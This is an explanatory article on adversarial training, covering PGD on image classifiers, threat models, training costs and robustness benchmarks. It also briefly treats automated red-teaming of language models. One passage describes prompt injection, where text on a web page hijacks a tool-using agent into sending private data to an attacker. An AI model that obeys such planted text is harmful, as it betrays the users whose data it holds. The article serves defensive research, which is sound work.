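# Adversarial training of neural networks, and why a smaller set of test situations makes failures cheaper to find

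## What adversarial training is and what must be fixed before it starts

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network fail less often. A program or a person searches for inputs that cause the network to give a wrong or harmful output, and the network then trains on those inputs. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers in the 2010s, and developers of language models now use versions of it against text written to make a model break its rules. The search usually takes the most effort, because a network can receive far more inputs than anyone could test. Much of the research is therefore about reducing that effort, and one way is to limit the inputs the network can receive.

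A neural network is a function $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input (such as the pixel values of a photograph) and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, of which there may be thousands or many billions. Each training example pairs an input with a correct answer $y$. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ gives a single number that is low when the network's output is close to $y$ and high when it is far off. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples until the average loss is low.

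A low average error on the training examples is of little use unless it carries over to new inputs. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a classifier trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs. It will probably classify colour pictures of them correctly, but it will fail on a picture of a fish. People cannot always predict which inputs will cause such failures.

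An adversarial example is an input found by searching for one on which the network fails. The search is quick because the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, instead of the parameters, shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term for images altered almost invisibly. The paper also showed that these changes do far more damage than random noise. When handwritten digits were covered in random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, about half were still classified correctly, but changes roughly a sixteenth as large, chosen by search, reduced accuracy to zero.

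Small changes to an image may fool a network because their effects add up, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Much of a network's computation is multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results. Suppose an image has $n$ pixels and the weights have average size $m$. Moving every pixel by $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. With 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.1 and a change of 0.1 per pixel, each pixel adds only 0.01 on average, but the sum moves by 7.84. Random noise moves some terms up and others down, so the changes cancel on average.

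### The loop and its formula

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. In one, the parameters stay fixed while a search looks for an input with a high loss. In the other, that input stays fixed while the parameters move to lower the loss on it. Then the search starts again, because the update has changed which inputs fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put both steps into one expression:

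$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In this formula, $\delta$ is a change to the input $x$, and $S$ is the set of all changes the attacker may make. The resulting inputs $x+\delta$ form the allowed set, which the search has to cover. The inner maximum is the highest loss on any input in that set. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over examples from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer minimum looks for the parameters that make the average as low as possible. Ordinary training uses the same expression without the inner maximum.

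Because of that maximum, the formula takes the worst case over the changes to each photograph, then averages over the photographs. If each photograph has 1,000 permitted variants and the network gets 999 of them right, its average-case performance over the variants is 99.9%, but its worst-case performance is zero, since every photograph has a variant that the network gets wrong.

If the value of the whole expression is close to zero, almost no example has a permitted change that fools the network, whatever method the attacker uses to look for one. This guarantee attracted Mądry and colleagues, but it applies only within $S$. It also assumes the true maximum loss, whereas a real search returns only the worst input it found, so the measured loss can be well below the true maximum.

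Each update treats the worst input as fixed, even though that input depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient at the worst input still gives a direction that lowers the maximum. The theorem does not strictly apply to neural networks, because they are not smooth everywhere and the search finds the worst input only approximately. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead, and the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily in their training runs.

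Researchers were using the loop before the formula was written down. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it, and mixed it into the training data of a small digit classifier. Its error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of the same size with only a standard penalty on large weights, though the gain appeared only when they generated examples for the outputs of each layer. Their search was too slow to take this much further. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, computing the gradient once and moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. They trained on a loss that gave equal weight to the original and the altered digits, and the error rate on adversarially altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Control networks trained on random changes of the same size still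 got 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarially altered digits wrong, which is fairly strong evidence that the improvement came from the search rather than from extra variety in the data.

Goodfellow recounted in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that attacks using more computation could still break networks trained against the one-step search. (He also credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with publishing gradient-based attacks earlier in 2013 than Szegedy's group.) Mądry and colleagues instead trained against projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and pulls the input back into the allowed set after each one. They traced their min-max formula to the statistician Abraham Wald.

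### Allowed set, failure test and access

Before anyone can run the inner search, they have to define a threat model, which specifies the inputs the search may try, what counts as a failure, and what the attacker can see and query.

For images, the allowed set usually contains every image that differs from the original by at most $\epsilon$ at each pixel. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", argues for limiting $\epsilon$ so that the altered image can keep the original's label. Testing a classifier on an input requires knowing the right label, and paying people to label everything that a search finds is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough that a picture of a cat still shows a cat, nobody has to label it again. On this view, $\epsilon$ should be as large as it can be without changing the right answer, whereas a common reading is that it must be small enough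 that nobody notices the change.

The test is meaningless if the allowed changes are too large. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under changes of up to 0.7 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can tell those images apart, so the 70% must have come from a weak search for changes that cause errors.

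Other kinds of input need other sets of allowed changes. For malicious software, a sensible set would be every rewrite that preserves the program's function. For text, small omissions in the specification matter. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) warns that evaluations can differ considerably when they let the attacker alter different numbers of tokens (word pieces).

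The test for failure has to match the attacker's goal. Someone trying to get past a face-recognition lock needs the system to mistake him for someone with access, and gains nothing if it mistakes him for a random stranger. Failure is harder to define for language models. In *Position*, a paper arguing that adversarial research on language models is not making progress, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user has just supplied. The output is harmful, but the "attack" has revealed no new weakness. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that some existing benchmarks count compliance with copyright as a security property. Developers can differ about how a model should treat copyrighted text, so a robustness score that includes copyright compliance mixes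 their policies with the model's stability under attack.

The attacker's access ranges from full knowledge of the parameters (a "white box") to none (a "black box"). Papers use "black box" loosely, and differ on whether the attacker can send trial inputs and whether he sees only the model's answer or also the probabilities behind it. For language models, some researchers also let him retrain the model, which would make the contest pointless for an image classifier. The order of moves matters just as much as access. According to Goodfellow, a defender who already has the attacks can train on them and will usually win. Once a network is deployed, though, the attacker moves last, because he can study the network before choosing his attack.

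### A pixel limit and a web page

Two threat models show how much these choices matter. For image classifiers, 8/255 per pixel is a standard limit. The agent in the other column is a language model that can use tools such as a browser and an email account. It is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text on the page makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

| | Image classifier | Agent that reads one web page |
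|---|---|---|
| Allowed set | Every image within 8/255 of the original at each pixel | Any text that the attacker can put on the page |
| Failure | The predicted label differs from the stored one | Private data reaches the attacker |
| Who decides | A program that compares two labels | A judge, often another language model, that reads a log of the run |
| Attacker's access | Parameters and gradients | Control of the page, perhaps with repeated tries |

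Computers store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the limit permits a shift of up to eight steps either way. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, consists of 3,072 such numbers. The allowed set around one image can hold up to $17^{3072}$ images, a number more than 3,700 digits long, which is too many to search. Checking a single candidate is easy, though, because it takes only 3,072 subtractions and a comparison of labels.

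This makes results easy to state and to dispute. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack on each image. The 45.8% is its robust accuracy, the share of test cases it still gets right after every one has been attacked. Anyone with the network's parameters can run a better attack, and each new failure it finds indisputably lowers the robust accuracy.

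There is no original version of the web page whose right answer can be reused, but part of the failure test can still be automated. A program can search outgoing messages for a known password, and Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an unauthorised action, such as sending an email, can be a clear, directly measurable outcome in a purpose-built simulation. However, such simulations are hard to extend to new tasks, and a text search would miss a password that the agent translated, described, or sent only in part, so the test still needs the judge.

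Such judges have reportedly agreed closely with people when assessing concrete actions by agents. In *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, people reviewed 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 96, and in the other four the judge had reported a successful attack where they saw none. *ASPI* (2026) measures agreement on prompt injection with a kappa score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.905 between the judge and the human raters but only 0.775 among the human raters, so even people do not fully agree on what counts as a leak or a hijacked action.

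Automated judges are much less reliable on harmful text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on the outputs of four models under five kinds of attack, and found the judges on average only slightly better than chance. People labelled only outputs that an earlier judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample mostly lacked plain refusals, which are easy for any judge to classify. The result therefore doesn't measure a judge's accuracy over everything a model writes, but it is directly relevant to adversarial training because flagged outputs are what the search supplies.

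A judge also makes more mistakes when a search gives it more outputs to check. Even a judge that looks excellent on a test set, wrongly flagging one harmless output in a thousand, will produce about ten false alarms over 10,000 independent attempts, and almost certainly at least one. The audit's sampling attack could make that many attempts. In one comparison in the audit, this attack had the highest attack success rate (the share of test cases on which an attack causes the failure) until a correction for false alarms put it last. During training, a false alarm also pushes the model away from an acceptable output, and a missed leak never enters the training data.

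### From small changes to any input at all

Research on images examined how classifiers behave near ordinary photographs. In February 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for using the same loop on a larger problem, in which a capable AI system does well in training but then does something catastrophic and irreversible on some rare input. Good average performance doesn't rule out such a failure. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) later wrote that the goal depends on the stakes, with average-case performance the priority unless a single action can be catastrophic, in which case worst-case failures must be eliminated.

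The inputs that worry Christiano need not be small changes of anything. Let $A$ be the set of all situations the system might face, and let $C(x, f_\theta(x))$ equal 1 if an overseer would call the system's output in situation $x$ catastrophic, and 0 otherwise. The aim becomes

$$\max_{x\in A} C\big(x, f_\theta(x)\big) = 0.$$

The objective no longer averages over examples, so even rare mistakes count. The inputs also don't inherit labels from existing examples, so training depends entirely on the overseer's judgment. In Christiano's plan, the overseer would have to be considerably smarter than the system being trained.

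He cared most about cases in which a system keeps acting competently but pursues a goal nobody intended. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to remove every failure of plain incompetence, such as erratic behaviour when a system meets something new. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which builds on his proposal, accordingly sets two requirements, high reward on average and acceptable behaviour in every case.

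A narrower target may make the overseer's job easier, because some outputs are unacceptable whatever the input. Rando and colleagues consider this argument using the example of instructions for making explosives, which a model should never give to anyone. They reply that an attacker can break the request into harmless-looking questions and assemble the answers himself, so even this rule is hard to define and test.

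Christiano himself recognised the plan's main weakness, which is that the adversary will probably miss some failures however long it searches. In his stylised example, finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. The twentieth then takes about twelve days, the thirtieth 34 years and the fortieth nearly 35,000 years, while new situations keep arising outside the laboratory. Most of his remedies would make the adversary's job easier. Developers could give it tools for reading the network's internal workings, let it control some of them directly, or change the system's inputs to a form that is easier to fake. He also wanted to combine the search with formal verification, which tries to prove that no bad input exists.

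One reply to Christiano argued that the adversary must find every way the system could fail, because the system could still fail if it encountered just one that the adversary missed. If a system has 100 separate kinds of catastrophic failure and the search has an independent 99% chance of catching each, it catches all of them only about 37% of the time. The commenter conceded that an adversary with enough extra information might find every failure, but it would be hard to know that it had.

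In the same exchange, the critic suspected that a worst-case guarantee would need orders of magnitude more queries than training itself, and that the ratio would grow with the complexity of the environment. The other side replied that this depends on the property being guaranteed. If avoiding catastrophe is easy for a network and the task it is learning is hard, checking might add little to the total number of queries. The critic agreed that his objection was not a general obstacle, and neither side had measurements.

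Later evidence tends to support the pessimists, at least on the pace of progress. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR.AI noted that some game-playing programs were superhuman on average but still highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, and said that worst-case robustness might continue to lag behind ability. Rando and colleagues accept that newer language models may be harder to attack than older ones, but they attribute this to better average-case behaviour and think worst-case security has barely improved.

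The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a plan that would avoid the need to find an example of every failure. It would estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe from the model's internal workings, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Missing an example would then matter less, provided the estimate stays accurate as training pushes it down. ARC presents the plan as a hope that depends on this and several other ingredients.

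## Training an image classifier against small changes

Most work on image classifiers uses the PGD method that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, or a variant of it. For each batch of training photographs, the program does the following:

1. It adds a random change to each photograph, staying within the limit at every pixel.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered photograph, and moves each pixel by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
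3. It sets any pixel that has gone past the limit back to the limit, then computes a new gradient and moves again, until it has taken $K$ steps.
4. It updates the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered photographs, using the original labels.

In symbols, one step of the search is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)$$

where $x^t$ is the photograph after $t$ steps and $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the projection described in item 3. With a per-pixel limit the projection is easy, because the program can clip each pixel separately. The search uses only the sign of the gradient because the limit also applies to each pixel separately. Changing a pixel that matters little uses up none of the allowance for the others.

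For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 colour levels each, with a limit of 8. For MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits, they took 40 steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each image gets a new random start every time it comes up in training, which happens many times, so they saw no benefit in running several searches per update.

### A linear example

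Consider a classifier that takes three numbers, computes the score $2x_1 - x_2 + x_3$, and answers "cat" if the score is positive. The input (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) is a cat, and its score is 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7. An attacker may change each number by up to 0.2. To lower the score as far as possible, he lowers the first and third numbers, whose weights are positive, and raises the second. This gives (0.1, 0.3, 0) and a score of −0.1, so the classifier gets the cat wrong. The score has fallen by 0.8, which is the limit times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 1). In general,

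$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} w\cdot(x+\delta)=w\cdot x-\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|.$$

PGD reaches the same point in stages. Suppose it starts from the random change (0.1, 0, −0.1) and takes steps of 0.1. The score goes from 0.8 to 0.4, then 0.1, then −0.1. On the second step the change to the third number would reach −0.3, so the projection sets it back to −0.2.

The classifier then trains on (0.1, 0.3, 0). For a linear score, the gradient with respect to the weights is the input, so a training step of size 1 adds (0.1, 0.3, 0) to the weights and makes them (2.1, −0.7, 1). The worst-case score rises from −0.1 to 0. A step of size 1 on the original input would have given weights of (2.3, −0.9, 1.2) and a worst-case score of −0.04. The unaltered cat would have scored 0.84 instead of 0.76, but the weights would have been larger overall, which would have let the attacker lower the score further.

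A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so one large enough step finds the worst change. In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, so PGD takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

### Why the update uses the input that the search found

In the linear example, the worst-case score is a simple formula, and its gradient with respect to the weights is exactly the altered input. For a network there is no such formula. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the highest loss that any allowed change can produce. Danskin's theorem gives the rate at which $\phi$ changes when the parameters move in a direction $h$:

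$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta^*}\; h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)$$

Here $\delta^*$ runs over all the changes that reach the highest loss. If there is only one, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient at the changed input, so it is right to train on that input. If several changes tie, a step lowers the worst-case loss only if it lowers the loss at all of them.

Mądry and colleagues overlooked this condition. They proved that moving along the gradient at one worst input raises the worst-case loss, and concluded that moving the opposite way must lower it. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that the conclusion is false. Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a counterexample with a single parameter $\theta$, a change $\delta$ between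 −1 and 1, and a loss equal to $\theta\delta$. The worst-case loss is then $|\theta|$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0$, where every change ties at a loss of zero. If the search returns $\delta = 1$ there, the gradient is 1 and training moves $\theta$ below zero. The change $\delta = -1$ then produces a positive loss, so even a tiny step raises the worst-case loss.

Near-ties in loss between different changes to an image seem to be common in real networks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several photographs. The final losses were tightly clustered, but the inputs that produced them were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set. Cevher also reports that searches from different starting points end at clearly different changes.

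The search may also stop at a local maximum, an input with a higher loss than its neighbours but not the highest in the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues apply the theorem to a smaller region in which that input has the highest loss. Training then makes progress within that region, and if the input fools the network, the step reduces that particular error. The step may not reduce a higher maximum elsewhere. The clustered losses suggest that gradient-based searches rarely miss a much higher maximum, though they can't rule out an isolated one.

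Latorre and colleagues also proposed a different update based on the correct reading of the theorem. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with it became robust faster early in training. But PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, two standard components, and the researchers concede that current theory can't explain why. The justification for training at the input that the search found is therefore mostly empirical.

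Proofs that the whole loop of attack and training converges exist only for simple cases, and other results suggest that it can fail to converge. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, prove that a PGD search converges in a two-layer network if it maximises a modified loss, but their result for the full training process assumes that a straight boundary can separate the classes. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, treat attack and training as a game in which each side makes its best reply to the other's last move. They prove that the game may never converge even for a linear classifier, although a stable and robust solution exists. *AT-Field* (2026) traces a similar problem to the training examples, and claims that updates on different batches can make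 the parameters cycle, so that even the training loss fails to converge.

### What the search costs

Each search step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, as does the parameter update. An update with $K$ search steps therefore takes about $K+1$ times as much computation as an ordinary one, or eight times as much with the seven steps Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

This rule slightly overestimates the computation required. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the arithmetic in a common ten-step method and found that it takes nine times as much as ordinary training, not eleven. An ordinary update takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, because its backward pass computes gradients for both the weights and the values passing through the network. The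 search needs no gradients for the weights, so each of its steps takes about two forward passes' worth, and ten steps take 20. The parameter update and some extra passes over the unaltered image add another seven, for a total of 27.

The loss usually levels off after a few steps, so extra steps bring diminishing returns, but they still find some failures that a shorter search misses. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 50.0% against a seven-step search and 45.8% against a 20-step one. Training with 20 steps instead of seven would have taken about 2.6 times as much computation per update. Step size matters too, because if the steps add up to less than the limit, a search that starts in the wrong place may never reach the worst change.

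The cheapest choice is a single step, which only about doubles the cost. It works if the loss is close to a straight line across the allowed set, which is more likely when the limit is small. At the standard CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, one-step training failed completely. Mądry and colleagues trained the same large network in three ways and tested each version on all 10,000 test images:

| Training | Unaltered images | One-step attack | 20-step PGD |
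|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on one-step attacks classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones, which is suspicious. A one-step attack produces a narrow range of changes, and the network had learned to recognise them. Against PGD, it did worse than the network with no adversarial training. Adding a small random change before the one-step attack didn't expose this weakness, because the network still scored 95.0%.

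One-step adversarial training can fail in a way researchers call catastrophic overfitting. The usual sign is that, during training, accuracy against the one-step attack jumps while accuracy against a multi-step attack, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), drops to near zero. Developers can watch for this by periodically running PGD on a few held-out images.

Two popular shortcuts are designed to keep most of the benefit of PGD with less computation. "Free" adversarial training uses one backward pass to compute the gradients for both the image and the weights, then updates both at once. It repeats each batch several times, keeping the altered images between repeats, and makes correspondingly fewer passes through the training set. The total computation stays close to that of ordinary training, but the weights change after every search step, so the search always relies partly on gradients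 from slightly older weights. "Fast" adversarial training takes one step from a random start, usually slightly longer than the limit. It is simple and needs little computation, but it can still lead to catastrophic overfitting.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows how suddenly one-step training can fail. It compared training methods on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, at four limits on the size of the change. At three of them, N-FGSM, a one-step method that adds random noise first, came within about one percentage point of ten-step PGD. At the fourth, where every method did worst, N-FGSM scored 0.00% and ten-step PGD scored 4.13%. A version with the paper's correction for catastrophic overfitting reached 3.46%. One-step training can therefore nearly match ten-step training with less computation at a small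 limit, but a good result there doesn't show that it will work at a larger one.

### The loss, the size of the network and the amount of data

PGD training as Mądry and colleagues designed it uses only the altered images. TRADES, a widely used alternative, separates accuracy from stability. Its loss is

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in S} D\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $D$ measures how far the network's output on the altered image differs from its output on the original. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the second penalises answers that change under attack. A developer can choose how much weight to put on stability by setting $\beta$.

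The best value of $\beta$ depends on the network. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 6 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 93.1%. Robust accuracy stayed close to 71% throughout and was highest at 3, so for this transformer, settings above 3 reduced ordinary accuracy without improving robustness. Earlier work had found 5 best for WideResNets, which are convolutional networks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, adds that some settings of TRADES produce gradient masking, which makes a network look more robust than it is.

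Robustness also requires a larger network, because the classifier has to keep a whole box around each point, not just the point itself, on the correct side of its boundary. Mądry and colleagues found that a very small network trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although the same network learned the ordinary task well. On CIFAR-10, widening the network raised accuracy on unaltered images from 79.4% to 87.3% and robust accuracy from 43.7% to 45.8%.

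More training data has made a much larger difference. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now use image generators to make millions more. Wu and colleagues varied the proportion of generated images while keeping other settings fixed, and used a 40-step PGD attack for this comparison:

| Share of generated images | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
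| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Transformers need a lot of data, so other networks would probably gain less from having more. Still, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet entirely on generated images and reached 71.7% accuracy against AutoAttack, above the previous record for that type of network.

In *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) found that adversarial training can lower robust accuracy when training examples are scarce. Their result concerns changes that a person can see, and the effect reverses once there is enough data.

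### Robust overfitting and lost accuracy

A network that avoids catastrophic overfitting can still lose robustness late in training, a problem called robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network trained with 10-step PGD and tested with a 20-step attack. Its robust accuracy on test images jumped at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the training program first reduced the size of its parameter updates, and then fell as training continued. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting happens with multi-step searches too, and robustness declines over many epochs without collapsing to zero.

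The usual remedy for robust overfitting is to stop training early. Wu and colleagues describe one influential recipe that sets aside 1,024 training images, attacks them with 40-step PGD in every epoch, and keeps the version of the network that does best on them. They used the last version instead. Training three times as long still raised their smaller transformer's score from 71.3% to 72.5%, so with 50 million generated images robust overfitting was apparently no longer much of a problem.

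Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, blame the formula. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability the network gives to the correct class. The search maximises the same loss, but a high cross-entropy doesn't always mean a wrong answer. Suppose there are ten classes, and the network gives one altered image a 40% probability for the correct class and under 7% for each of the others. The network is still right, and the loss is 0.92. For another altered image, it gives the correct class 45% and a single wrong class 55%. The network is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. A search for the highest loss would return the first image and miss the failure.

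An alternative method, called BETA, searches for the change that raises a wrong class's score as far as possible above the correct class's score. It tries each wrong class in turn and keeps the best result. The network still trains on cross-entropy, so the attack and the training no longer have exactly opposite objectives. Cevher, who co-wrote the paper on BETA, shows training curves in which robust overfitting doesn't occur. The drawback is the amount of computation, because with ten classes the program needs nine searches per image if it runs them all in full. The evidence also comes mainly from the people who developed the method.

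Even successful adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this drop for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. Where possible, he compared each with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a limit of 4/255, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. About half of the matches are only approximate, and the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 points when only exact matches are counted. Only two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point.

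The averages include many older models, and the gap in accuracy on unaltered images has narrowed. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.7% on these images, compared with 87.5% for all 98 models on that list. The best ordinary classifier still does better, at 99.5%. It gets about one image in 200 wrong, while the ten robust models get about one in 16 wrong. A developer who expects few attacks may reasonably prefer the ordinary classifier.

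### From 45.8% to 75.3%

In Mądry and colleagues' first results on MNIST, their network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. On CIFAR-10, their other collection of images, accuracy under attack was only 45.8%, which they called "far from satisfactory".

Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their adversarially trained MNIST network used only three of its 32 filters, and that each of the three did little more than set faint pixels to zero. This removes many small changes because the digits are mostly pure black and white. Colour photographs aren't divided so sharply into light and dark. When Mądry and colleagues tried building these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

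Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen a long way since then:

| Network | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% (20-step PGD) |
| Leaderboard best before 2024 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Leaderboard best in 2026, according to Bunzel | 93.6% | 75.3% |

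All the later figures come from AutoAttack, which is stronger than the attack used in 2017, so the true improvement is probably somewhat larger than the table shows. But progress has slowed. The models on the leaderboard that Bunzel examined in 2026 all date from 2024 or earlier. The leaderboard does omit Wu and colleagues' transformer, since that model exceeds 95.3% accuracy on unaltered images and no CIFAR-10 model listed at this limit does, but the transformer would not have ranked first for robustness.

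Bartoldson and colleagues had forecast slow progress. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes on between 5 million and 100 million generated images of varying quality, more than 230 runs in all, and fitted a formula to the results. For perfect training images it has the form

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. Making the network and the data larger shrinks the first two terms but leaves $E$. When they converted this remaining loss into accuracy, robust accuracy levelled off at about 90%.

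According to the formula, the previous record-holder was too large for the computation spent on it, and a network with less than a third of the parameters then beat it by about one point using the same amount of computation. The formula also predicted that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The study's best network had used a little over $10^{21}$ operations, about a billion times fewer.

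The team also investigated why accuracy was forecast to level off below 100%. Three of its members tried to classify the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best network, and they often got them wrong too. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the forecast ceiling. Using the three people's answers and GPT-4's, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly matched their labels. The attack had blurred some objects beyond recognition and made others look convincingly like something else, such as turning a horse into a different animal.

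For about 7% of the test images, changes within the 8/255 limit apparently alter the right answer, which the limit is supposed to prevent. Excluding those images would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The close match between the human figure and the forecast may be partly luck, because three people from one team are a small sample and the assumption that people would get every other image right is generous.

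The leaderboard record has risen by 1.6 points since 2024, which fits the forecast of slow growth but hardly tests the ceiling, because the record is still almost 15 points short of 90%. The forecast is also based only on WideResNets. Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer did slightly better than a standard large WideResNet after the same number of epochs, with a little over half the computation per image. A better design could therefore reach a given accuracy with less computation than the formula predicts, but it couldn't recover the right answer from an image that no longer shows it.

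## Searching for failures in open-ended text

PGD works on photographs because each pixel can change slightly, but text doesn't allow such small changes. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how to change those numbers to make a bad output more likely. But the changed numbers usually match no token in the vocabulary, so the program has to substitute some other token, and the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of that substitution.

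The number of possible inputs only partly explains why text is hard to search for failures. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens, far fewer than the images within 8/255 of one CIFAR-10 photograph. Prompts would need to be about 800 tokens long to outnumber those images. The images are still easier to search, because the loss changes fairly smoothly between them and they keep the original's label. Changing one word of a prompt can turn a harmless request into a harmful one, so each output has to be judged separately.

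Most automatic attacks on language models avoid the problem of judging open-ended text, as Ziegler and colleagues observed. Researchers either choose a task that a program can grade, or make only small changes to the input that they assume don't change the correct answer. When neither is possible, finding each failure requires writing candidate inputs, running the model on them and judging the results.

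### Sampling from a language model

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the whole search in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model wrote questions, the chatbot under test answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, served as both the question writer and the chatbot. The prompt for writing questions was just the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. The classifier was a much smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot.

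The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of the half a million questions, or 3.7%. The researchers then tried to raise the rate by showing the question-writing model examples that had already worked, fine-tuning it on them, and using reinforcement learning to reward it for each offensive reply. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to over 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible had often worked. With a stronger penalty for drifting from its earlier wording, the model wrote questions that were about as varied and as likely to succeed as those of paid human attackers.

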